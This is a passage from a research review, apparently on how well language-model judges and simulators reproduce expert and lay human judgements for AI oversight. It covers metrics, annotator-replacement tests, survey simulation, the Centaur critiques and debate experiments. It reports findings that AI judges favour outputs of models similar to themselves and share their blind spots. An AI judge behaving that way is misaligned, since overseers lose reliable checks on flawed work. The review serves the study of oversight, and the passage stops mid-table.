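d = ∫ |F(x) − S_n(x)| dx.

For a simulated judge, F(x) is the share of simulated scores at or below x, and S_n(x) is the share of the n human scores at or below x. If the two curves coincide, d is zero.

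The result is in the same units as the scores, so a d of 10 on a 100-point scale means a difference of ten points. The analyst doesn't have to choose any settings, and d can be calculated from even a single measurement. In one example from Ferson and his co-authors, a model predicts values spread narrowly around 2 and the only observation is 4, so d is 2. When the prediction is also a single value, d is the difference between the prediction and the observation.

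The area metric also detects differences that comparing averages would miss. *Model Validation under Both Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Oberkampf and Ferson, 2007) points out that comparing means measures the mismatch only at the expected value. Suppose half of the human scores are 20 and half are 80, while every simulated score is 50. The averages are equal, but d is 30. The paper also contrasts the area, which is in the units of the measurement, with hypothesis tests, which express a mismatch as a probability.

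Its weakness for simulated judges is that it compares the two sets of scores without regard to which plan each score belongs to. Suppose the experts give four plans scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70, and three simulated judges score the same plans:

| Simulated scores | Area metric | Correlation | Average difference per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 60, 50, 40 (reversed) | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| 50, 60, 70, 80 (ten points higher) | 10 | 1 | 10 |
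| 25, 45, 65, 85 (contrasts doubled) | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The judge with reversed scores ranks the worst plan first, but has a perfect area of 0 because it gives the same four scores as the experts. In the second row, the two curves differ by a quarter at every score between 40 and 80, so the area is 40 × 0.25 = 10. The judge in the third row has the same three results as the second, although its fault is different. Subtracting ten points would correct the second judge, but the third would still exaggerate every difference between plans. To tell the two apart, the laboratory also has to compare the averages and spreads of the scores.

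Errors in opposite directions also cancel out in accept-or-reject verdicts. If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the area metric is the difference between the acceptance rates, which in the 400-plan example is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. A judge that wrongly accepted 56 plans and wrongly rejected 56 others would have an area of 0.

Ferson and colleagues give a similar warning about weather models. A model that is out of phase with the seasons, and so forecasts summer temperatures in winter, could reproduce the year's distribution of daily temperatures exactly even though its forecasts had a correlation close to −1 with the real temperatures. It would be a terrible weather model, but the same result would be perfect for a climate model meant to predict only the distribution. Similarly, matching the distribution of the experts' judgments is enough for a judge that the laboratory uses only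 to estimate how many plans the experts would accept, but not for one that picks plans.

There is a way to keep the area metric and still test predictions about individual plans. The judge predicts a whole distribution of possible expert scores for each plan, F_i, and the laboratory works out where the actual score X_i falls in it:

u_i = F_i(X_i).

If the judge predicted an 80% chance that the score would be 60 or lower and the score is 60, u_i is 0.8. When the predictions are good, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cluster near 0 means the experts score plans lower than the judge predicts. Ferson and colleagues use this transformation to pool comparisons of different quantities, such as rainfall and temperature, although the resulting area no longer has the original units.

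Sometimes the laboratory knows a human verdict only roughly, such as that an expert would score a plan between 50 and 70. For such cases, Oberkampf and Ferson measure the shortest distance between the ranges that the evidence allows, so a simulated score of 65 would count as zero distance. They stress that zero means no evidence of disagreement, which is weaker than perfect agreement. A judge that always predicted "somewhere between 0 and 100" would never be wrong by this measure, so the laboratory also has to check how precise the judge's predictions are.

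### Comparison with human agreement

A laboratory needs to know how well people agree with each other before it can interpret any of these numbers. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) collected ten datasets in which several people had labelled the same items. In one, crowd-workers chose which of 16 kinds of relationship linked two associated words, and pairs of workers agreed only 33% of the time. In another, crowd-workers labelled the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and pairs agreed 86% of the time. If a simulated judge agreed with people 60% of the time, that would be excellent on the first task but poor on the second.

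A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, although people often call human–human agreement a ceiling. Suppose the experts share a view of each plan, and each expert independently gives the verdict that fits it 90% of the time. Two experts then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of plans. A model that always gives the shared verdict agrees with each expert 90% of the time, because only the expert makes random errors. If the experts decide by a majority of three, their verdict fits the shared view about 97% of the time. So if the laboratory measures its simulated judge against a majority verdict, it should also measure a single expert against the majority of the others.

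When the target is one particular expert, the relevant comparison is with that expert's own consistency. The laboratory can ask the expert to judge some of the plans again, after enough time that the first verdicts are no longer fresh in memory. If the expert repeats the original verdict a share R of the time, the best possible agreement with any one of the expert's verdicts lies between

R and (1 + √(2R − 1)) / 2.

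For R = 0.82, the limit ranges from 82%, if the expert decides some plans as if by coin toss and is perfectly consistent on the rest, to 90%, if the expert is equally likely to change their answer on every plan. A simulated judge that agrees with this expert 82% of the time is therefore at or fairly near the limit, whereas the same agreement with a perfectly consistent expert would leave a lot of room for improvement.

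Correlations have a similar limit. If an expert's first and second scores correlate at 0.81 and their errors are random, even a perfect model of the expert's underlying opinion would correlate at only √0.81 = 0.9 with one set of scores.

Agreement among human experts reflects noise as well as skill, so low agreement does not justify a low standard for the simulated judge. If the experts agree with each other on only 60% of plans, a simulated judge that agrees with them at the same rate is as good as one of them, but the laboratory may still have no verdict it can rely on.

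### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Calderon and colleagues offer a statistical test, with a yes-or-no answer, of whether a model matches the rest of a group of annotators (people who label the items) about as well as a member of the group does. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the model and that annotator agree with the others. Suppose experts A and B accept a plan, expert C rejects it, and the model accepts it. With C left out, the model agrees with both remaining experts and C agrees with neither, so the model does better. With A left out, the model and A each agree with B and disagree with C, so they tie. Over all the plans that annotator j labelled, ρ_j^f is the share on which the model does at least as well as annotator j, and ρ_j^h is the share on which annotator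 j does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. For numerical scores, the test uses distance from the other annotators' scores instead of agreement.

The model "wins" against annotator j if the data reject the hypothesis

ρ_j^f ≤ ρ_j^h − ε

at a chosen level of significance, with a correction for testing several annotators. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them. The allowance ε reflects the fact that a model is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd-workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.

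Whether a model passes can depend little on its raw accuracy. On the word-relationship task, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed even though it matched the majority label only 39% of the time. On a task that asked experts to compare two conversations with chatbots, GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time but won against none of the experts.

Calderon and colleagues rank models by average advantage, the average of ρ_j^f, which is the probability that the model does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator. This usually gives much the same ranking as accuracy or correlation, but it did not on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries that experts rated from 1 to 5. There Mistral-v3 had a higher average advantage than GPT-4o (0.62 versus 0.48) despite a much lower correlation (0.12 versus 0.54). They attribute this partly to unbalanced ratings. When most items get similar ratings, a model can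 stay close to people by giving nearly everything the usual rating, even if it doesn't distinguish better items from worse ones.

When ε is 0.2, a model can win against an expert, given enough data, even if the expert does at least as well as the model on 85% of items and the model does at least as well as the expert on only 70%. This margin may be reasonable when the alternative is to hire another expert for a research dataset. It is harder to defend in oversight when mistakes are dangerous, because the test is most lenient towards models that replace the most qualified people. For high-stakes work, Calderon and colleagues suggest requiring the model to win against more than half of the annotators.

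The test also rewards conformity. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge, by their measure, always gives the majority label or the average score, so a model that reproduced the group's spread of opinion would do worse. The result also depends on who the annotators are. A model may pass when compared with careless annotators, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report human agreement alongside the result.

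Their procedure requires the same people to label all the items, or at least a good number of them. Many datasets don't meet this condition. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, replace it with a test that doesn't need to know who gave which label. A computer repeatedly draws a random sample of items, picks three human labels for each, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for this all-human panel, R_h. It then replaces one of the three labels on each item with the model's and calculates alpha again, R_m. With panels of three, the permitted loss is

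ε = 0.1 × (1 − R_h),

and the model passes if R_m − R_h + ε is above zero in at least about 95% of the samples. If human agreement is 0.60, the mixed panel may fall to 0.56. If it is 0.90, the mixed panel may fall only to 0.89. The allowance therefore shrinks where people agree closely.

Omar and colleagues checked their test on simulated annotators, where they knew the right labels. With 200 items, 98% of the models that were more accurate than the annotators passed, as did fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. They also checked the test on a real dataset of small photographs with independently established answers. Eight of the nine combinations of a model and a prompting method that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of a model with a dataset, so a laboratory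 can't assume that its own judge would pass.

The test is not meaningful when people barely agree. A model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A model can also pass without reflecting a minority's views. In a simulation with two groups of annotators who saw the items differently, models that followed the larger group passed easily. When each group's perspective matters, Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately in each group. A stricter version of the test also fails a model that makes the panel agree too much.

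Replacing one member of a panel of three is a smaller change than letting the simulated judge decide 19,600 plans alone. Passing the test would support treating the judge as one more expert, but a single expert is less reliable than a panel. In the earlier example, one expert matches the shared view 90% of the time, compared with 97% for a majority of three.

### Items with no single right label

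All the measures described so far treat each human verdict as a fixed answer. But a rater may think several answers are reasonable, depending on how they read the instructions. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that making such a rater pick one answer can lead developers to choose the wrong judge.

Suppose raters decide whether a comment is toxic, and 20% think that only "yes" is reasonable, 50% think that only "no" is, and 30% think that both are. If those 30% split evenly when they have to choose, the result is 35% "yes" and 65% "no". A second comment might get the same result from raters who see no ambiguity at all. A moderator who wants to remove any comment that at least half of the raters consider possibly toxic would remove the first comment, because 50% consider "yes" reasonable, but keep the second, because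 only 35% do.

Guerdan and colleagues call the first way of asking "forced choice." In the alternative, which they call a "response set," raters mark every answer they find reasonable. The researchers prove that forced choices reveal the underlying response sets only if the task gives raters a separate option for each combination of reasonable answers, such as a "maybe" that they must choose when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Without these options, infinitely many patterns of opinion fit the same data.

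People and models may also settle ambiguous cases differently. A model that always answers "no" when both answers seem reasonable will look as though it disagrees with people who answer "yes", even if they read the comment in the same way. Guerdan and colleagues therefore describe each item by the share of raters who include each option in their response set, which is (0.5, 0.8) for the first comment above. They do the same for the judge, by asking it several times, and take the average squared distance between the two:

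MSE = E[‖Y^J − Y^H‖²],

where Y^J is the judge's list of shares for an item and Y^H is the human one.

A test of this measure covered nine commercial language models and 11 rating tasks, on properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. The judge that scored best on each agreement metric then had to make the same decisions as people about which outputs to block, and estimate what share of outputs had some property. Judges chosen using forced-choice metrics performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using the response-set measure.

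In an earlier version of the experiments, with eight models, forced-choice ratings on the toxicity task ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small second from last, although Mistral Small matched human decisions best. In the same experiments, a forced-choice metric favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet for rating whether summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have increased the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points.

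These results depend on simulated human response sets, because the datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues varied the probability that a rater who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, using the range of values they measured in the models. For fluency alone, those values ran from 0.1 to 0.53. The experiments therefore show how badly forced choice can mislead under plausible conditions, but the size of the effect with real raters depends on how often they would have marked more than one answer.

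The remedies are fairly cheap. The laboratory can remove ambiguity from the task, for instance by telling its experts to choose "revise" if a plan is sound but needs equipment that the laboratory would have to buy. Where that isn't possible, it can ask for response sets, which takes raters more effort. If it already has forced choices, collecting both kinds of answer for about 100 items was enough in Guerdan and colleagues' experiments to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets. If it can't collect anything more, the best of the forced-choice metrics was usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human answers to the judge's,

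D = Σ Y_k^H · log(Y_k^H / Y_k^J),

where Y_k^H and Y_k^J are the shares of human and simulated answers that choose option k. It grows quickly when the judge almost never gives an answer that many people give.

### Choosing a metric for a use

The right metric measures the error that would do harm, which depends on how the judge is used. If the laboratory in the 400-plan example uses the judge to discard plans, it loses 6% of the good ones. If it uses the judge to approve plans without further review, it lets through 47% of the plans that people rejected.

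| Use of the simulated judge | Most informative measure |
|---|---|
| Discarding plans | Share of the plans experts accept that the judge rejects |
| Approving plans | Share of the plans experts reject that the judge accepts |
| Acting when a score crosses a threshold | Both error rates at that threshold |
| Choosing the best few plans | Rank correlation among the strongest plans |
| Estimating the experts' acceptance rate | Difference between acceptance rates |
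| Estimating the spread of scores across all plans | Area metric |
| Deciding which plans to send to an expert | Calibration error and Brier score |
| Reproducing disagreement among experts | Area metric or Kullback–Leibler divergence for each plan, then averaged |
| Adding a judge to an expert panel | Annotator replacement test |
| Judging under ambiguous criteria | Squared distance between response sets |

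The laboratory should choose the measure, and the worst result it would accept, before it sees the scores. With this many metrics, almost any judge will look good on one of them. The laboratory should also report a confidence interval, since 56 errors in 120 plans gives only an estimate of the true error rate. If it uses the judge to reward the plan-writing model, it also needs to measure advantage correlation, which compares how the judge and the experts score an answer relative to other answers to the same prompt.

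## How closely language models reproduce human judgements

The laboratory can use its 400 plans to test how well its own simulated judge performs, and published comparisons between models and people to learn what to expect and which weaknesses to look for. Most of these comparisons use surveys or psychology experiments, in which people state their own opinions or make their own choices. There is less evidence about how well models can assess somebody else's work as an expert would, which is what oversight requires.

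### Agreement with human evaluators

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 language models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 items that people had already rated for qualities such as translation quality, the factual consistency of summaries and the safety of chatbot conversations. The models received the raters' original instructions where these were available. For some datasets, the researchers also measured how well one person's ratings matched the group's combined ratings.

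GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study, ranged from close agreement with people to none (κ is Cohen's kappa, and ρ is a rank correlation):

| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | One person against the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, ordinary items | κ | 0.84 | – |
| Following instructions, adversarial items | κ | 0.58 | – |
| Factual consistency of summaries | κ | 0.72 | 0.74 |
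| Quality of recipes | ρ | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English–German translation (2020 data) | ρ | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Quality of conversation (Topical Chat) | ρ | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Medical safety | κ | 0.01 | – |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | κ | −0.24 | 0.27 |

On most tasks with a human score for comparison, the models scored well below it, so disagreement among the raters doesn't fully explain the low scores. Refusals explain some of them, because the researchers substituted a random judgement whenever a model refused or gave an unusable answer. This happened most often on safety questions. The drop on adversarial items matters for oversight because these items are meant to mislead a judge. Other models dropped further than GPT-4o, with Gemini 1.5 falling from 0.79 to 0.29.

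Bavaresco and colleagues found that on graded scales, all 11 models correlated less well with experts than with non-experts. They speculate that non-experts may rely more on surface features, to which language models are also sensitive. But the two groups mostly rated different datasets, so the experts' tasks may have been harder to simulate. One set of safety ratings has labels from both groups, and on it GPT-4o agreed about equally poorly with each (κ of −0.20 and −0.22).

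The models' judgements also matched people's more closely on text written by humans than on text written by machines, which makes up almost all the text an overseer deals with.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and DeepSeek v4-Pro's results in EuroExec suggest that newer ones can do better. The unevenness across tasks is probably a better guide than the scores. Because of it, a laboratory can't infer how well a judge will assess research plans from how well it assesses summaries.

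### Predicting missing contract terms

Courts must sometimes decide what the parties to a contract would have agreed about an event the contract doesn't cover. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a negotiated term from real contracts, described an event that would have triggered it, and asked people and language models to predict the original term. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Practising lawyers were right 59% of the time, and the models 88%.

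This is strong evidence that the models were accurate, but it also limits how well they could have simulated the readers. If a reader is right on 50% of the questions and a model on 88%, they can both be right on at most 50% and both be wrong on at most 12%, so they give the same answer at most 62% of the time. For the lawyers, the limit is 71%. A court therefore has more reason to consult the model to recover the parties' own bargain than to learn how ordinary readers would understand the contract.

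Arbel and Hoffman tested whether the models were using the contracts. When they rewrote a contract to reverse its direction, the predictions changed to match, and when they withheld the contract, accuracy fell. They attribute about two thirds of the models' success to general expectations about how deals work and one third to the specific wording. The models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. A simulated judge of research plans could similarly agree with the experts on typical plans but miss the reasons for an unexpected verdict.

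Arbel and Hoffman cite critics who object to using models in legal interpretation because the answers depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein add that no experiment could show that such answers are correct, because nobody has access to the true legal meaning. Removing a known term from a contract avoids this second objection for matters the parties settled, but it gives no direct evidence about questions they never considered.

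### Survey answers and everyday choices

The broadest comparisons use survey answers and choices in experiments. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that include political opinions, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, gambles and factual questions, with participants from more than 130 countries. A model receives a multiple-choice question and a description of a group, and must predict what share of the group chose each answer.

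SimBench scores the prediction by comparing its error with that of a guess that gives every option an equal share:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)).

Here P is the human distribution, Q is the model's prediction and U is the equal guess. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. Suppose 80% of people would divert a runaway train to save lives and a model predicts 65%. The model is off by 0.15 and the equal guess by 0.30, so the model scores 50. (The benchmark actually divides by the average error of the equal guess across a whole dataset, since the formula fails when people split evenly.)

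Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.80 out of 100. This means its predictions had about 40% less error than a guess that gave every answer the same probability. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Giving models more time to reason made little difference. Claude's score fell to 39.46, while o4-mini's rose from 27.77 to 28.99. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation makes models' answers too rational to match people's, which are often quick.

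The models did best on standard opinion surveys and worse on choices such as gambles and moral dilemmas. On questions about manipulativeness, belief in conspiracies and how funny jokes are, they often did worse than a guess that gave every answer equal probability. Rating jokes is closer to oversight than most of these tasks, because people are judging something other than themselves.

Across eight models, SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.939 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but only 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics. This suggests that better-informed models will be better simulators, although eight models are few and larger models tend to do well on both SimBench and MMLU-Pro. However, *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) ran 12 models through 30 tests and found that smaller models often beat larger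 ones. The lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite came first with 63.63 out of 100. GPT-4.1 came last with 50.36 despite being near the top on SimBench, so skill at simulating one kind of response evidently doesn't guarantee skill at another.

### Loss of variety

Models are better at predicting what most people think than at predicting how far people disagree. This is partly because of instruction tuning, which trains a raw language model to be an assistant that follows requests. Hu and colleagues compared 13 raw models with their tuned versions. They read probabilities directly from the raw models and asked the tuned models to state percentages, because these methods get the best predictions from each kind of model.

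Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly all agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew (r = −0.942), and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8. Normalised entropy is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly. On a question with two options, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. Above 0.8, the tuned models scored worse than the untuned ones. In a statistical breakdown, tuning directly added 6.46 points, probably because the models followed instructions better, and indirectly removed 1.74 points because they concentrated on too few answers.

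Experts who would split 70 to 30 in favour of accepting a plan are more divided than 76 to 24. The finding concerns survey populations and may not hold for expert panels, but it is a reason for the laboratory to check contested plans separately.

Telling a model which group to simulate can make its predictions worse. When Hu and colleagues asked five of the best models to predict the answers of a particular demographic group, every model's average score fell. The loss was largest for groups defined by religious practice (9.91 points) and smallest for those defined by gender (1.24 points). The researchers had picked questions on which the groups differed most, so losses on ordinary questions are probably smaller. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) describe a related fault called flattening, in which a model answering as members of a group gives less varied answers than the real members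 do. A laboratory that prompts a model to act as ten different clinicians may therefore get ten similar, stereotypical answers.

The problem persists in recent models. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash play the participants in 15 social science experiments. They compared the results with those from the human participants, a smaller open model (Qwen3.6), and Chiron, a version of Qwen3.6 they had trained on human data.

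The four untrained models got the direction of an effect right 79% to 83% of the time, but they greatly exaggerated its size. The researchers measured size by Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, a d of 0.8 is large. If people's average scores differ by 5 points between two conditions, with a standard deviation of 20, d is 0.25. If simulated people show the same 5-point difference but a standard deviation of only 5, d is 1.

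| Model | Average error in Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.25 to 3.90 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.80 |
| Chiron | 0.22 |

In one experiment, all three larger models gave answers with no variation within a pair of conditions. The untrained models also produced effects in comparisons where the human data showed no significant effect. They correctly showed no effect in only two to five of these comparisons, whereas Chiron did so in 14.

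Ye and colleagues blame instruction tuning and similar training for the larger models' distortions. Their comparison can't establish this, because the models differ in many other ways, but the explanation fits the SimBench results. Because of these distortions, an oversight researcher who uses simulated judges to test whether a new debate format changes people's verdicts may get the direction right but greatly overestimate the improvement.

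Chiron's results show that training on human data can restore much of the variety. That training used published results from 63 other experiments, and a laboratory would need comparable data from experts.

### Simulating particular people

Another way to preserve variety is to simulate individuals, using what each of them has said or done. In 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered questions as each person. These agents matched the participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if a person repeated 80% of their answers, an agent with 85% relative accuracy would match 68% of that person's answers.

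This is among the most favourable results in the field, and it accounts for people's own inconsistency. But the agents answered questions about people's attitudes and lives, so the study doesn't show that a two-hour interview with a clinician would let a model predict which medical answers the clinician would reject.

Later work on such "digital twins" has had more mixed results. Ye and colleagues showed models part of a person's record, such as questionnaire answers or posts, and asked them to predict the rest. Across 29 kinds of record, the three large 2026 models were right on 39% to 42% of the questions on average, and Chiron on 50%. Chiron led the best competitor by about ten percentage points on the 25 kinds of record where it had trained on other people's answers, but by only two points on the four that were new to it. Most of its advantage therefore came from having seen human answers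 to the same kind of question.

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) tests models on long records of people's real behaviour, including online shopping. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 44.55, and most models scored between 32 and 41. Human predictors given the same records did substantially better, so the records contained useful information that the models did not use.

Picking the most likely answer and predicting the spread of answers are also different skills. *Posterior Twins* (2026) compares its authors' own simulation systems with general models on 226 examples. It measures the accuracy of each system's top answer and the distance between the predicted and actual distributions. For single scores, this distance is the same as the area metric.

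| System | Accuracy of top answer | Distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 3.99 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.9% | 2.59 |
| TL-Twin Beta (the authors' system) | 72.8% | 2.20 |

With 226 examples, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the ranking in the middle column is uncertain. Even so, there is no sign that the newer GPT-5.5 reproduces the distribution better than GPT-5.4.

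### Judges that share a model's mistakes

How a simulated judge differs from human judges may depend on whose work it is judging. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which measures how similar two models are by the overlap in their mistakes. The adjustment is needed because accurate models often agree simply because they are both right.

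Earlier research had shown that language-model judges favour their own output. Using this measure, the study finds that they also give higher scores to models similar to themselves. The study also finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

Unlike the survey results, this evidence concerns evaluation directly. If the plan-writing model overlooks a kind of confounding factor, a judge built on a similar model is likely to overlook it too and approve plans that a human expert would reject. Testing the judge on plans written by people could miss the problem, because people make different mistakes. The laboratory's 400 plans are a better test because the plan-writing model wrote them, but the result may no longer hold once the laboratory replaces either model.

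The same study reports that when developers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, the strong model's improvement depends heavily on the two models knowing different things.

### Centaur and the question of process

A model that matches people's answers may still reach them in a different way. Researchers have argued about this most over Centaur. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. They built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, an open language model, on Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In a typical experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and see how many points they win. Psych-101 records the instructions, choices and results as text, and Centaur predicts each choice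 from the text before it.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest, then tried it on experiments that were missing from the training data. They measured the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people actually chose:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
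| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New structure (three options instead of two) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A model that always gave the actual choice a probability of 64% would score 0.44, and a probability of 57% would give a score of 0.56. Centaur also behaved plausibly when it continued from its own choices instead of a person's. On one slot-machine task, it averaged 54.12 points and people averaged 52.78.

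Some of the evidence is more directly about whether Centaur reaches its choices the way people do. Its internal activations predicted people's brain activity during one of the tasks better than Llama's did. This shows that the activations contain information related to that brain activity, but not that Centaur performs the same steps as a brain. The uncertainty in Centaur's predictions also helped predict how long people took to respond, but this adds little evidence about process because the uncertainty is calculated from the same predicted choices.

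Critics have tested Centaur by removing information that people would need. Xie and Zhu report in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that it beat specialised models even when its input contained no description of the task. On other tasks, it did worse than the specialised models without the history of earlier choices. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

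Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, used the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They tried three changes:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened in each round. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J. Centaur again beat the specialised models on all four tasks, whereas a model that obeyed would have predicted people badly.
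- They removed everything except the sequence of choices. Centaur still did significantly better than the specialised models on two of the four tasks.

Centaur predicted people better with the original text than under any of these conditions, so it was using some of the missing information. The first test is also weaker than it looks, because the record often reveals what the task is. In a gardening task, for example, the record includes how many points a tree would have earned if the participant had planted it. The third test removes such clues, and its results are harder to reconcile with the idea that Centaur works through the task as a person does.

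Other critics looked for behaviour that no human could produce. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks basic human limits and behaves implausibly under simple manipulations. O'Grady (2025), in a news article for *Science*, describes complaints that the model recalls too many digits and has superhuman reaction times. Psych-101 includes a digit-recall task on which Centaur predicted people's responses better than a specialised model did, so a model can fit human responses well on average and still fail in obvious ways. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives the example of a task that separates people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever was last rewarded. Centaur reproduced the mix of strategies, although it has no explicit mechanism for planning ahead.

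In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) offer a partial defence by showing that the 14 smaller models they trained on Psych-101 did not rely on choice history alone. When they masked the content of the stimuli and feedback after training, but kept the text format and choice history, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance. The exact figure needs some caution, because losing information should only reduce a model to chance. The unfamiliar masked text probably misled the models as well.

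Their results also suggest that such training may not generalise widely. All 14 models with the training beat the best model without it on Psych-101, but only three did so on 18 new experiments. Centaur scored 8.54 on SimBench, while an ordinary instruction-tuned Llama of the same size scored 16.56, although both improved on the raw model. Oh and Gobet conclude that models of this kind are useful for estimating how predictable people are in familiar experiments, but are not theories of how people think.

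A model that predicts a population's choices well may still predict an individual's choices poorly. Psych-101 doesn't link the same person's choices across experiments, so *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) collected data from 591 people who each did several tasks. One test was predicting a person's choices about risk and delay from their behaviour in a different kind of task. A model trained the way Centaur was had a negative log-likelihood of 0.802 (lower is better), compared with 0.754 for a small language model without that training and 0.720 for a model trained on the linked data.

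The laboratory could adapt the critics' method to its own judge by deleting the methods section from each of the 400 plans and running the judge again. If agreement with the experts' original verdicts hardly falls, the judge may be relying on something else, such as the quality of the writing. The experts may be relying on it too, which the laboratory can test by giving some of them the shortened plans.

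## Whether simulated judges respond to debate as people do

Most of the comparisons so far show a person and a model the same fixed item and count how often their verdicts match. But an oversight method changes what the judge sees, and researchers who test one want to know how much it changes the verdicts. Suppose a simulated judge matches the laboratory's experts exactly when they read a plan alone, but never changes its verdicts after a debate. Researchers who relied on it would conclude that debate is useless, even if debate helped the experts a great deal. If the simulated judge were instead easier to persuade than the experts, researchers would overestimate how much debate helps.

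### How debate moved people

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people and several language models on ten scientific and technological topics. Each topic has a true and a false general statement, such as that engineers have or have not built aircraft that fly reliably faster than sound, and ten pairs of specific statements. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one is that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.

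Participants first chose the general statement they believed, then a specific one, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two specific statements over three rounds. Others questioned a one-sided adviser, a single copy that argued for either the true or the false statement. Participants then chose again.

| Condition and general belief | People | Right before | Right after |
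|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.30% | 57.61% |
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 61.70% | 70.21% |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 20.00% | 44.44% |
| Adviser, all | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Adviser, true belief | 48 | 60.42% | 58.33% |
| Adviser, false belief | 32 | 37.50% | 34.38% |

The overall rise with debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the small fall with the adviser is not. The adviser did not make people more accurate, but it raised their average confidence from 57 to 73, more than debate did (58 to 68).

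The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the adviser group, where a larger share of people started with true beliefs. The debate group had only 92 people, so its final accuracy isn't clearly better than guessing. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question on a different subtopic, such as whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.43% of the time, also not significantly better than chance.

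### How debate moved model judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same task to five commercial models, which judged nearly every debate twice, with the order of the arguments swapped the second time. The counts in the last two columns were calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.30% | 57.61% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
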